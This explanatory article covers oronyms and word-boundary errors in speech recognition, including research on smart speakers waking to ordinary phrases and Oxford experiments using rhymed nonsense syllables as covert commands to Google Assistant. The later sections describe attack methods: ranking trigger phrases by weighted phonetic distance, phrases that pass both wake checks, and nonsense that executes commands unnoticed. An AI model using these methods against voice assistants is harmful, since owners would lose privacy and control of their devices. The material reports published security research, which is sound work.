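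### Keeping rival divisions alive

In continuous speech, any word in the vocabulary might start at almost any moment, and the decoder has to consider these possibilities without listing every sentence they could form. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994) calls such speech far more difficult to recognise than separate words.

The decoder works through the frames in order, extending many partial transcripts at once. After the first three phonemes of the example, /r/, /e/ and /k/, one partial transcript has completed the word "wreck", while another is still partway through "recognize". The next phoneme, /ə/, is the word "a", the start of "an" or the middle of "recognize", depending on the transcript. The decoder updates each transcript's score and moves on to the next frame.

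It can store the results in a word lattice, a network in which each link is a word with a start time, an end time and its scores. A lattice for a one-second recording might contain these links, with invented times:

| Word | Start (seconds) | End (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| "recognize" | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| "speech" | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| "wreck" | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| "a" | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| "nice" | 0.28 | 0.65 |
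| "an" | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| "ice" | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| "beach" | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Every chain of words that runs from 0 to 1 second without a gap or overlap is a candidate transcript, and this lattice has three. "Speech" starts earlier than "beach" because it includes part of the hiss, which otherwise belongs to "nice" or "ice". "Beach" cannot follow "recognize" here because there would be a gap of a tenth of a second between them. A real lattice often holds several copies of a word with slightly different times, and one of them might allow "recognize beach".

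A recording with ten separate places where the sound fits either of two words has 1,024 possible transcripts. Because these transcripts share links, a lattice can represent all of them with 20 links, plus those for the words in between.

Lattices still grow too large unless the decoder prunes them. A common method, beam search, drops any partial transcript whose score falls below the current best by more than a set amount, called the beam width. Pruning can remove the candidate that would have won, as the scores above show. With λ = 1 and β = 3, "wreck a nice beach" should win by −122 to −123. After 0.22 seconds, however, the word "wreck" is complete and has received its language score of −8 and its bonus of 3, while "recognize" is unfinished and has received neither. Both have matched the same three phonemes, so their acoustic scores are equal and "wreck" is behind by 5. If the beam width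 is 4, the decoder drops "wreck" and outputs "recognize speech" instead.

Many decoders reduce this problem by applying an estimated language score before a word is complete. The estimate is based on the most probable word that begins with the sounds so far. A wider beam also helps, but it takes more time and memory.

Some systems simplify the lattice into a confusion network, a row of slots with alternative words in each. This suits "pin" and "bin", which compete for the same slot. Rival divisions fit less neatly, because "recognize speech" has to leave two of the four slots empty:

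| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wreck" or "recognize" | "a" or nothing | "nice" or nothing | "beach" or "speech" |

The network now also permits "recognize a beach", which combines words from two incompatible divisions.

Confusion networks are useful when a person repeats a phrase to correct an error. Vertanen and Kristensson used them to merge the first recognition with the spoken correction, taking account of which words were likely to have been wrong. Together with several simpler techniques, this raised the share of corrections recognised correctly from 21 to 53 per cent. Vertanen and Kristensson did not separate boundary errors from other errors. Nearly half of the corrections still failed, so repeating a phrase does not reliably produce the intended word boundaries.

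### Choosing again with common sense

Once a decoder has produced several candidates, another program can reorder them. Lieberman, Faaborg and colleagues (2005) tried to do this with everyday knowledge in *How to wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense*. The title is also an oronym, for "how to recognize speech using common sense". "Common sense" becomes "calm incense" when the word boundary moves back one syllable, joining the end of "common" to "sense".

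Henry Lieberman and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complained that correcting dictation software was slow and frustrating, because users had to open a list of alternatives and choose the right one whenever the software picked the wrong candidate. Their program checked the candidates against a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, built from 700,000 statements about everyday life. They wrote that this often filtered out implausible candidates that remained after the usual acoustic and word-frequency scoring.

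The program supplements the language score with common-sense knowledge. Word frequencies can show that "nice beach" is a common phrase, but not that people rarely want to wreck one. MIT Media Lab's *Using Common-Sense Reasoning to Improve Voice Recognition* describes the project as also using what the person had said earlier. That might have helped it recognise Bob Ladd's story correctly, because the road and the parking would have made the beach a more likely topic.

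Other engineers doubted that this was the best place to look for improvements. In a report on the MIT network at about that time, the trade site TMCnet quoted David Nahamoo of IBM Research, who said that the evidence for such methods in speech recognition "still has to be shown". He expected more from better acoustic models. Jim Glass, a speech researcher at MIT, told the site that sophisticated linguistic models had begun to improve results on some tasks but had been hard to get working.

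Nahamoo's bet makes sense for near oronyms, since a better acoustic model might detect a faint /g/ in "recognize" and distinguish the two phrases. It would help less with exact oronyms, where the recording may contain no juncture cues.

Second-pass scoring is now common in recognisers. *Multilingual Re-Scoring Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, a Google patent application by Chen, Gaur and colleagues (2022), describes a first pass that produces a fixed number of candidates and a second pass that scores each one again. In *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI*, Asano, Hassan and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to supply context for conversations with a definite task, then rank candidates by how well they fit that context. Their method does not need data about what the user has said before. It can use knowledge of the task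 much as Lieberman's group used knowledge of everyday life, without needing a collection of 700,000 statements.

None of these methods can choose a candidate that is missing from the list. If the first pass pruned "wreck" after a fifth of a second, common-sense knowledge about beaches applied later can't restore it.

### How neural recognisers mark a boundary

End-to-end recognisers learn to write word boundaries as part of the text, and different designs do this in different ways.

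In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network's output symbols include the space as well as the letters and the blank. Without the blanks and repeated labels, the output for "a name" is a, space, n, a, m, e, and the output for "an aim" is a, n, space, a, i, m.

The training transcripts contain spaces but do not mark when each space occurs in the recording. As The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) explains, CTC deals with this by adding up the probability of the desired text over every possible alignment with the sound. For a recording of only three frames and the text "hi", there are five alignments: h-h-i, h-i-i, h-i-blank, h-blank-i and blank-h-i. Because all five count in training, the network can learn to write a space between two words without learning exactly when the first word ended. Attackers who have a copy of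 the network can use the same sum to push a recording towards a transcript of their choice.

CTC predicts the label of each frame from the sound alone, without checking which labels it has given to other frames. An oronym often requires several letters to change together, and this can go wrong. Suppose that a network gives a 55 per cent chance to a space before the /n/ and 45 per cent to one after it. It also gives 55 per cent to the spelling "aim" and 45 per cent to "ame". Treating the two choices as independent gives:

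| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a naim" | 0.55 × 0.55 | about 30% |
| "a name" | 0.55 × 0.45 | about 25% |
| "an aim" | 0.45 × 0.55 | about 25% |
| "an ame" | 0.45 × 0.45 | about 20% |

The most probable output mixes the two readings and contains a word that doesn't exist. An added language model would normally rule out this output, and the choice between the two real phrases would then depend on frequency and context.

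Encoder-decoder recognisers avoid most such mixtures. The encoder processes the sound, and the decoder writes the transcript one piece at a time, taking into account both the sound and what it has already written. The pieces, also called tokens, are usually whole common words and fragments of rarer ones. In many vocabularies a token that starts a word carries a mark, shown here as an underscore:

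_recogn + ize + _speech

_wreck + _a + _nice + _beach

The exact fragments depend on the vocabulary. A fragment such as "_wreck" specifies both a word boundary and a word, so the network selects them together. After it outputs "_an", the fragments "_ice" and "_aim" become more probable and "_nice" less so, which keeps the spelling consistent with the chosen boundary.

A decoder that always takes the most probable next token can commit to the wrong phrase at the first token. Suppose "_wreck" has a probability of 52 per cent and "_recogn" 45 per cent. The decoder starts with "_wreck", and if the next three tokens have probabilities of 90, 80 and 60 per cent, the whole phrase ends up at about 22 per cent. Starting with "_recogn", followed by "ize" at 98 per cent and "_speech" at 90 per cent, would have given about 40 per cent. Beam search keeps both beginnings long enough to find the more probable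 phrase. The network can also use sound from later in the recording when it predicts the first token, so evidence about the final consonants may already have affected the choice.

Engineers often still combine such a network with a separate language model, using a formula much like the earlier one. The first term changes from log P(X|W) to log P(W|X), the log of the probability the network assigns to the words given the sound. This probability already reflects the network's bias toward common wording, so adding a language model counts some of that bias twice. Engineers can estimate the overlap and subtract it. A word or token bonus remains useful because every extra token multiplies in another probability and lowers the total.

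This preference harms the recognition of rare phrases most. Van Gysel, Wu and colleagues point out in *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* that recordings with accurate transcripts are expensive and may contain few recent or unusual film titles. If someone asks a media player for Tompkins's *How to Wreck a Nice Beach*, a network that has never seen the title is unlikely to transcribe it correctly. People make similar errors with unfamiliar names. One Language Log reader heard the name of a radio sponsor as "Zipper Cruder dot com" before working out that it was ZipRecruiter.

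In recognisers built on large language models, the model that writes the transcript first learns from a huge amount of text which words are likely. This gives it a prior, an expectation about the words before any sound comes in. The prior can cover a whole conversation, so the Sardinian road would count as evidence for the beach. But it is spread through the same network that interprets the sound, so there is no single λ to reduce when the prior produces words the speaker didn't say.

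The standard example may be a poor test of such a model. "Wreck a nice beach" is rare in ordinary English but common in texts about speech recognition, which may well be in the model's training data. The model might therefore transcribe the phrase correctly partly because the pun is famous. Less familiar oronyms would be a better test.

### Tests of recognisers on oronyms

No published benchmark seems to measure how often the recognisers of 2025 and 2026 divide an oronym wrongly, or to report boundary errors separately, though a small test may exist under another name. The available evidence consists of individual errors and studies with other aims.

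Some lecture slides on speech recognition from UC San Diego contain examples from real use. Most of the text was apparently dictated, with the mistakes left in. "High amplitude noise can always win" became "I am putting noise can always win", and a heading that should presumably have begun with "Homophones" begins with "On the phones". Both errors add boundaries inside a long word and change some of the sounds. A psychologist would recognise the pattern in "On the phones", which has a false boundary before the strong syllable "phones". But the software may not have followed the stress rule, since a preference for common words could produce the same result.

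*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) uses a hypothetical example, an exact oronym, to question how researchers count errors. The project adapted a recogniser to one man, Paulo, whose speech other people find hard to understand. An app would turn his words into text and read the text aloud. If he said "I want ice cream" and the recogniser wrote "I want I scream", that would count as two errors in four words, but a person listening to the synthetic voice would probably not notice because the phrases sound the same. (A good synthetic voice might still put a puff of air after the /k/ of "cream" and not of "scream".) The same error could matter a great deal for a voice assistant, which acts on the written words. The project did not test oronyms.

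Comparing transcripts phoneme by phoneme would help to isolate errors caused by moved word boundaries. Joseph Picone and colleagues, whom Liberman quotes, suggested this in 1986 and gave "wreck a nice beach" as one of their reasons. The phrase has three errors against the twelve phonemes of "recognize speech", a phoneme error rate of 25 per cent, while its word error rate is 200 per cent. "I scream" for "ice cream" has no phoneme errors. If the phonemes match but the words are wrong, the cause must be a homophone or a moved boundary, and the position of the spaces would show which.

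Such a test would also need carefully chosen recordings. Synthetic speech is cheap to produce, but *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (2023) found that it can cause false alarms, which are errors caused by the artificial voice rather than a weakness in the recogniser. In one case the recogniser wrote "ask the nation" for "asked the nation", losing a consonant at the edge of a word. The study also found errors with true homophones, such as "toll" and "tole", and described these as an open problem. If a synthetic voice failed to produce natural juncture, an oronym would be harder to recognise than in human speech, and testers would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the recogniser.

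The test would need recordings of people saying both phrases in each pair, in sentences where either would make sense. If it included only the more common phrase, a recogniser could get a perfect score by ignoring the word boundary and always choosing that phrase. With equal numbers of both, the same strategy would be right only half the time, and a recogniser would have to use the sound to score higher.

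## Everyday phrases that wake smart speakers

"Cocaine noodles" sounds enough like "OK Google" to start Google's voice assistant. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues noted in a footnote to their 2015 paper, *Cocaine Noodles*, that Google Now, an earlier version of the assistant, often mistook the first phrase for the second, and they credited others with noticing it. The rest of the paper is about commands that they distorted until people could hardly understand them. The table lines up the two phrases, with oʊ for the vowel of "go", eɪ for the vowel of "day" and uː for the vowel of "food".

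| Phrase | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | – | oʊ | k | eɪ | – | g | uː | g | ə | l | – |
| "cocaine noodles" | k | oʊ | k | eɪ | n | n | uː | d | ə | l | z |

Six of the eight phonemes in "OK Google", including all four vowels, appear in the same order in "cocaine noodles". The word boundary is in nearly the same place, since the second word of each phrase starts one consonant before the "oo". When a smart speaker confuses the two phrases, the mistake comes mostly from substituted and added consonants.

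An accidental trigger is a sound that a voice assistant mistakes for its wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) measured how often ordinary speech contains accidental triggers.

### Thirteen days of talk

The researchers put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. Four were Amazon Echo Dots, each set to a different wake word. Three more ran assistants from Google, Apple and Microsoft. Of the other four, three used Standard Chinese and one used German.

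The main test used 13 collections of American English audio, each 24 hours long. Five were television series, four were news programmes and four were sets of recordings that speech engineers use, including one recorded at dinner parties. The researchers also played German and Chinese programmes and about six hours of environmental noise. The noise did not wake any of the speakers.

A smart speaker lights up when it detects its wake word, so the team taped a light sensor over each indicator. They played every collection twice, because a device divides the sound into frames at slightly different points each time and may respond differently. Whenever a light came on, they replayed the ten seconds around that moment ten more times. Two people then independently checked that nobody in the clip had said the wake word. They also excluded related words, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

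| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1.6 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 3.1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3.9 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 4.7 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 7.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 13.6 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 34.7 |

A home where nobody talks for most of the day would have fewer false wake-ups than these rates imply. The counts did not differ noticeably between male and female voices.

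A separate team, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), found rates of the same order in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They played 134 hours of television to seven speakers in the United States and repeated the test in Britain, where one of the models was not on sale. Their highest reported rate was 0.95 false wake-ups an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words.

The two teams seem to disagree about how reliably triggers work when replayed. Dubois and colleagues found that most did not wake the speaker again when they replayed the same audio. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays. Part of the difference is probably because Schönherr and colleagues used the replays both to confirm each trigger and to grade it, so their figures left out sounds that woke a speaker once and never again.

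The size of their published collection is also less certain than news reports suggested. The 2020 paper reported more than 1,000 verified triggers, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), reports more than 350.

### The second check

Schönherr and colleagues broke into the software of a first-generation Echo to see what happens after a false match. The detector scores the sound from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the Echo lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the device sends nothing.

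Since 2017 Amazon has checked these uploads with a more powerful recogniser on its servers. If that recogniser does not find the wake word, it signals the Echo to stop, usually within a second or two, and the assistant ignores any question that followed. By then the Echo has sent a second or two of conversation, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server also mistakes the phrase for the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more. Apple, Google and Microsoft also check on their servers.

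About half of the accidental triggers passed the second check, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's servers did much better and let through only 8 of 197. The researchers had to infer most of these results from how long the light stayed on, counting anything over two seconds as a pass.

In examples that Schönherr and colleagues posted on their website, "a letter" passed both checks as "Alexa", and "Hey Jerry" passed both as "Hey Siri". "We like some privacy" woke the Echo, but Amazon's servers rejected it. Any of these phrases can cause a device to send private speech to its manufacturer. An attacker who wants the assistant to carry out a command needs a phrase that passes both checks.

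### Why the detector has no word boundaries

The detector on the device repeatedly tests whether the latest stretch of sound fits one stored pattern; it doesn't transcribe the conversation. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the model for "Computer" took up less than two megabytes. A detector this small has no large dictionary or language model, which a traditional recogniser uses to divide sound into words. It receives "and the zone" as an unbroken run of phonemes, some of which match "Amazon".

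Few listeners would notice that "tobacco" ends with something close to "echo", because the two words compete for recognition and "tobacco" accounts for all of the sound. The detector has no entry for "tobacco" to compete with "Echo", so a good enough match for "Echo" wakes the device regardless of what came before it.

The recogniser on the server can recognise other words, which may be why it catches so many false matches. Its own mistakes are harder to explain. Its designers may have made it favour the wake word, since most of the recordings it receives probably contain one. It might then transcribe "a letter" as "Alexa" in the same way that a recogniser chooses "recognize speech" over "wreck a nice beach".

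### Where the boundaries fall

The known triggers differ in whether a word boundary falls inside the sounds that match the wake word, and in whether the wake word has a boundary at the same point.

| Boundary inside the match | Examples |
|---|---|
| In neither | "unacceptable" and "election" for "Alexa"; "tobacco" for "Echo"; "commuter" for "Computer" |
| Only in the trigger | "and the zone" for "Amazon"; "a letter" and "a lesson" for "Alexa" |
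| Only in the wake phrase | "Daiquiri" for "Hey Siri" |
| In both, at about the same place | "a city" and "Hey Jerry" for "Hey Siri"; "OK, cool" for "OK Google" |

*Alexa and Co. hear more than we think* (Schlichtmeier, 2020) lists "daiquiri" and "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") among the phrases that woke smart speakers in the German tests. "Am Sonntag", which is common in German weather forecasts, is one of the clearest examples of an ambiguous word boundary. The /s/ of "Sonntag" sounds like an English /z/, so the phrase begins "am zon", which is close to "Amazon" with a word boundary in place of the middle vowel.

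Mistaking "a city" for "Hey Siri" depends less on the word boundary than it first appears to, because both phrases have two words and the second begins at the /s/. The same sounds would have to change if each phrase were a single word. "Unacceptable" can be mistaken for "Alexa" without any word boundary, since its first six phonemes resemble "Alexa" with an /n/ in place of the /l/.

Even in "and the zone" and "am Sonntag", some of the sounds differ from those of the wake word, so none of these triggers is an exact oronym. But because the detector ignores word boundaries, the end of one word and the start of the next can combine into a match, and speech offers far more such combinations than a dictionary has words. Hackaday's *Smart Speakers Accidentally Listen Up To 19 Times A Day* (2020) described a group of these combinations, from early results by Dubois and colleagues. A phrase whose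 first word contained an "ay" sound, such as "they" or "may", tended to wake a Google Home Mini if a hard /g/ followed.

Dubois and colleagues found that many triggers had no clear resemblance to the wake word. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke the device set to "Alexa", and a ringing telephone in *New Girl* woke the one set to "Amazon".

### Counting the changes

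To find triggers without playing days of television, Schönherr and colleagues measured how far each word or phrase is from a wake word. They looked up the phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary of more than 130,000 words and counted the smallest number of changes that would turn the wake word into the candidate. This count is an edit distance. Their formula is:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

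- S is the number of phonemes replaced, D the number dropped and I the number added.
- N is the number of phonemes in the wake word.
- s, d and i set how much each type of change costs.

Take "a city", with "a" pronounced "uh", and compare it with "Hey Susie", a phrase chosen only for illustration:

| Phrase | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Siri" | h | eɪ | s | ɪ | r | iː |
| "a city" | – | ə | s | ɪ | t | iː |
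| "Hey Susie" | h | eɪ | s | uː | z | iː |

If every change costs 1, "a city" has one dropped phoneme and two replaced ones, for a distance of 3/6, or 0.50. "Hey Susie" has two replacements and a distance of 0.33, so it counts as the closer match. (A speaker who stresses the "a" and says "ay city" removes one of the changes and ties with "Hey Susie".)

Equal costs ignore how alike the sounds are. An /h/ is quiet and easy to miss. In American speech the /t/ of "city" is a quick tap of the tongue, much nearer to an /r/ than a /z/ is. Suppose the costs reflect this, with these invented values:

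| Change | Cost | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| drop /h/ | 0.3 | "a city" |
| eɪ becomes ə | 0.4 | "a city" |
| /r/ becomes /t/ | 0.5 | "a city" |
| ɪ becomes uː | 0.9 | "Hey Susie" |
| /r/ becomes /z/ | 1.2 | "Hey Susie" |

The costs for "a city" add up to 1.2, and dividing by 6 gives 0.20. The costs for "Hey Susie" add up to 2.1, which gives 0.35. "A city" is now the closer match, even though it has more changes.

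To estimate how much changing each phoneme affects recognition, Schönherr and colleagues gave a trained recogniser a synthetic recording of a word and its correct phonemes. They then removed or replaced one phoneme in the written version and measured how much worse the recording fitted it. For each phoneme, they averaged the results over 100 words and ten synthetic voices.

They played 50,000 English words to the speakers and chose the values of s, d and i that best predicted which words would wake a device. These were 1.46 for a replaced phoneme, 1.30 for a dropped one and 0.24 for an added one. With these factors, the invented costs give 0.28 for "a city" and 0.51 for "Hey Susie".

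The low penalty for added sounds is consistent with a detector that is little affected by the sounds around a match. "Tobacco" has three phonemes before the part that resembles "Echo", and one vowel that differs. With equal penalties, its distance from "Echo" is 1.33, which would put it far down any list. With the fitted factors alone, the distance falls to 0.73.

The researchers fitted the method to eight wake words and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. They counted how many of the 100 closest words woke the device. Across all nine wake words, they found 56 triggers with equal weights and 96 with the full method. For "Computer", 32 of the 100 closest words worked. The full method did worse than equal weights for "Cortana" and "Hey Cortana".

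These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The 50,000 words produced 826 triggers, but the researchers kept only the 255 that the formula could rank among the closest 500 words under some choice of weights. They removed the rest partly because two of the devices respond to two wake phrases, and partly because they wanted only triggers that sound like the wake word. Phonetic distance is therefore useful for finding some triggers, but not for estimating how many exist.

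The team used the same method to search for phrases. From the dinner-party transcripts, they took the 100 single words, word pairs and three-word sequences closest to each wake word and had synthetic voices read them out.

| Length of phrase that worked | "Alexa" | "Amazon" | "Computer" | "Echo" | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 7 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Two words | 10 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 41 |
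| Three words | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the triggers listed for "Echo" and "Amazon" are phrases, so a manufacturer who checked only single words would have missed them. Some phrases add a word to one that already resembles the wake word, as in "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon". In others, the match spans several words, as in "all acts of" for "Alexa".

### Real voices

A trigger that works with a synthetic voice may fail with a human one. Siegert, in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (2021), asked volunteers to record the 89 words and phrases in the table above. After discarding incomplete sets, he had 5,251 recordings from 76 people, most of them non-native English speakers. He played each recording twice to an Echo Dot.

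Only 150 recordings, just under 3 per cent, woke the device, and they covered 35 of the phrases. Single words worked more often than longer phrases. Twenty-two speakers never woke the device, while others did so with up to eight of their recordings. Age, sex, native language and recording quality did not explain the difference.

Intonation was the only feature that seemed to matter. People who woke the device varied their pitch more than people who never did. In "collects", for example, pitch tended to rise in the recordings that woke the device and fall in the others. But people who woke it once or twice varied their pitch more than those who did so three times or more. Siegert had expected people who woke the device to vary their pitch less, since people tend to speak to machines in a flatter voice.

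Siegert also found that speaking rate made no difference, whether or not he counted the pauses between words, so there was no sign that running the words together helped a phrase wake a speaker. This result would be expected from a detector that ignores word boundaries, but the volunteers read the phrases in isolation. Words would blend more in conversation, which he left for later work.

Of the 35 successful items, 25 have more than one word. In about half of these, a single word contains the whole match, as "parmesan" does in "is that parmesan". In the others, the match crosses a word boundary, as in "apples on" for "Amazon" and "heck are" for "Echo". This division is based on how the written phrases would sound, and a few could belong to either group.

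### Missed and false wake-ups

A manufacturer could stop most false wake-ups by requiring a closer match to the wake word, but the device would then miss more genuine requests. Users notice a missed request at once and have to repeat themselves, but they may not notice a false wake-up if the only sign is a brief light. Dorothea Kolossa, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study, said in Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn’t* that manufacturers deliberately make the devices "somewhat forgiving" for this reason.

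The Echo lowers the score it requires to wake from 0.57 to 0.43 while playing music or carrying a call, because the user is then harder to hear. At the lower setting, it accepts sounds that it would otherwise reject as near misses.

Manufacturers have tried other ways to limit the damage. In April 2020, Google began letting users adjust how readily its speakers respond. Amazon keeps acoustic fingerprints, short summaries of known recordings, so that an Echo can ignore its own advertisements. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined could store 50 fingerprints, and Amazon's servers held a larger set. Fingerprints only help with recordings that Amazon has already identified or that set off many devices at once, so they don't prevent a family conversation from waking the speaker. Several companies paused employee reviews of users' recordings after news reports revealed them in 2019.

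Schönherr and colleagues propose running a full recogniser on the smart speaker, which would upload a short clip for checking only after finding a real command. The recogniser would use a vocabulary before any audio left the home, so it could recognise "am Sonntag" as two words instead of mishearing it as "Amazon". They also suggest a privacy mode that users would end by saying "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa", because a conversation is very unlikely to produce three false matches in a row.

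The counts are for devices and software from 2019 to early 2021. Manufacturers change their detectors through updates, so the counts are not a reliable guide to speakers in use in 2026.

### Choosing a wake word

A manufacturer can also pick a wake word that few phrases resemble. Amazon's designers wanted something people rarely say, and they liked the soft vowels and the "x" of "Alexa". Other choices had less to do with sound. One of Siri's founders had a co-worker with that name, and "OK Google" advertises the company.

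Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. In their test of single words, "Cortana" had 45 accidental triggers and "Hey Cortana" had 38. "Echo", the shortest wake word, had only 23, and they suggest that a wake word's distance from common words matters more than its length.

That distance depends on the language. In the same episodes of *Modern Family*, "Computer" had nine accidental triggers in English and one in the German dub. "Echo" is a poor choice for a Chinese-speaking home because the device often confuses it with *dàgē*, "big brother".

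One engineering project tested the principle by identifying sound sequences that recur often in English, ranking possible wake words by how little they resembled those sequences, and counting false wake-ups. The first set of recordings showed little benefit, but with a more comprehensive set, the well-ranked words triggered 3.4 times on average and the poorly ranked ones 17.4 times. "OK Google" triggered only once, while "Alexa" and "Hey Siri" did noticeably worse.

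The poor result for "Hey Siri" conflicts with the chamber tests, where Apple's speaker had the fewest false wake-ups of the English-language devices. A wake phrase's performance evidently depends on the detector. To find a phrase that wakes a particular speaker, an attacker would have to test candidates on that model, and could start with those at the shortest phonetic distance from the wake phrase.

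## Nonsense syllables that Google Assistant heard as commands

In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) spoke the nonsense phrase "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times. It transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The Assistant apparently had no way to write down a non-word, so it wrote the nearest real words. The Oxford researchers then looked for nonsense whose nearest real words formed a command.

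An accidental trigger only wakes a device, but nonsense that the device also hears as a command could make it act. A person in the room might not know that anyone had spoken to it.

### Sorting attacks by what people hear

Bispham classifies attacks on voice assistants by what a person nearby would perceive. In an overt attack, people hear an ordinary command, as in the Burger King advertisement. In a covert attack, they perceive silence, noise, music, nonsense or "missense". Nonsense combines the sounds or words of a language in ways that mean nothing. Missense is her term for speech that the assistant mishears or misinterprets as a command, but that people understand as something unrelated. An example would be playing "wreck a nice beach" to an assistant that transcribes it as an instruction to recognise speech.

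She chose human perception as the basis because it changes more slowly than technology. A new kind of recogniser may have different weaknesses, but people will still hear an attack as one of these things.

Bispham also claims that no attack can belong to two categories, which is harder to accept because her volunteers disagreed about what they heard. Most found no meaning in the syllables "hurn zof yight", but one heard "hands off the yacht". The same recording would therefore be nonsense for most people and missense for that listener.

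### The pilot experiment

The researchers chose five short commands: "what's my name", "turn on light", "turn off light", "turn light red" and "turn light blue". A program made a rhyme for each word by replacing the consonants at its start, or by adding a consonant if the word began with a vowel. It discarded any rhyme that appeared in a standard computer list of English words. "Turn off light" could become "hurn zof yight", and "Hey Google" could become "tay dooble".

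The program produced far more nonsense phrases than anyone could test, so the researchers tested random samples. It found 40 non-words that rhyme with "turn", 38 for "on" and 28 for "light", which makes 42,560 versions of "turn on light" alone. This was a black-box attack on a version of Google Assistant for software developers, which let the researchers read its transcripts.

The researchers first fed synthetic speech to the Assistant as audio files, without a loudspeaker or microphone. In about 2,000 tests, they found 15 nonsense phrases that worked as commands, three for each of five target commands, but none for a sixth, "who am I". Nonsense versions of the wake phrase worked more often, with 15 successes in about 200 tests.

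Next they joined every successful wake phrase to every successful command and played the 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone, using Amazon's Alexa voice. Four combinations worked. One turned a light on and three turned it red. All four began with "tay dooble", and the other 14 wake phrases produced no successes. The four combinations did not work reliably when repeated, although the few audio files that the researchers had retested all worked again. The researchers suggest that the microphone, its distance from the phone or background noise may have been responsible.

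To find out what people would hear, the researchers played 12 of the successful recordings, and two clear greetings as a check, to 20 native English speakers online. Seventeen sets of answers were valid (the thesis gives 19). Three listeners recognised "turn on light" in one recording. Nobody recognised "Hey Google", and eight people found no meaning in any of the nonsense recordings.

Three of the listeners heard a command in the successful recordings, so the paper's discussion slightly overstates the result by saying that none did. Others came close, such as one who wrote "turn left red" for "strurn yight stred", a version of "turn light red". The volunteers were listening for meaning with no other sound to distract them, so people at home might notice less of the speech, though they would easily notice a light turning red.

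### A larger experiment

The pilot's success rate for commands was below 1 per cent. For the main experiment in her thesis, Bispham replaced one word at a time, kept the versions that worked, and then combined them. For example, "turn on gight" and "shurn thron light" could both pass as "turn on light", so she could combine them into "shurn thron gight".

| Target phrase | Success with one word replaced | Success with every word replaced |
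|---|---|---|
| "Hey Google" | 52 of 412 (13%) | 18 of 75 (24%) |
| "Who am I" | 46 of 65 (71%) | 18 of 146 (12%) |
| "What's my name" | 56 of 82 (68%) | 57 of 141 (40%) |
| "Turn on light" | 44 of 106 (42%) | 65 of 134 (49%) |
| "Turn off light" | 52 of 109 (48%) | 83 of 142 (58%) |
| "Turn light red" | 3 of 93 (3%) | none |
| "Turn light blue" | 41 of 86 (48%) | 63 of 99 (64%) |

These rates are for audio files. Every non-word in the right-hand column had already passed an earlier test, so the column does not show how often random nonsense would work. The filtering may not explain all of the improvement over the pilot, because Bispham also changed the synthetic voice. She found no clear reason for the poor result with "turn light red".

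The improvement mostly disappeared when the sound travelled through a room. Bispham played 35 distorted commands through loudspeakers, some with every word replaced and some with only a few. Four worked, though she gives the rate as 4 in 40, apparently counting the five undistorted commands as well. All four kept at least the word "Hey", and three were versions of "what's my name". Keeping "Google" didn't help, as none of the 15 commands that began with something like "zhay Google" woke the Assistant. Two other commands woke it but had no further effect, including "zhay lookle sploo blam strai", in which every word was nonsense.

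Six people listened to each set of commands, starting with the most distorted version. When every word was nonsense, 29 of 30 answers reported no meaning. But an attacker needs a recording that also triggers a command when played through the air, and none of those versions had done so.

Bispham counts two nonsense phrases, "Hey wooble thots snai zame" and "Hey wooble what's grai zhame", as fully successful covert attacks. The Assistant responded to both as "what's my name", and no listener identified the whole command. However, four of the six people who heard the first phrase identified part of the command, as did three of the six who heard the second. Someone who hears a strange voice say "Hey" and perhaps "name" beside a smart speaker may well guess that the voice is giving it a command.

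### Six months later

Google retrains its recogniser and changes it without notice, so Bispham tested the nonsense syllables from the pilot again after six months. Eight of the 15 wake phrases and eight of the 15 commands that had worked in the pilot no longer did.

An attacker relying on old recordings would have found that about half no longer worked. But 40 nonsense commands that had failed in the pilot now succeeded, including 24 for "who am I", for which the researchers had originally found none that worked. The true number may be higher, because Bispham counted an old failure as a success only if the Assistant transcribed the command exactly. There were too many old failures to check by hand whether the Assistant had acted on a slightly different wording.

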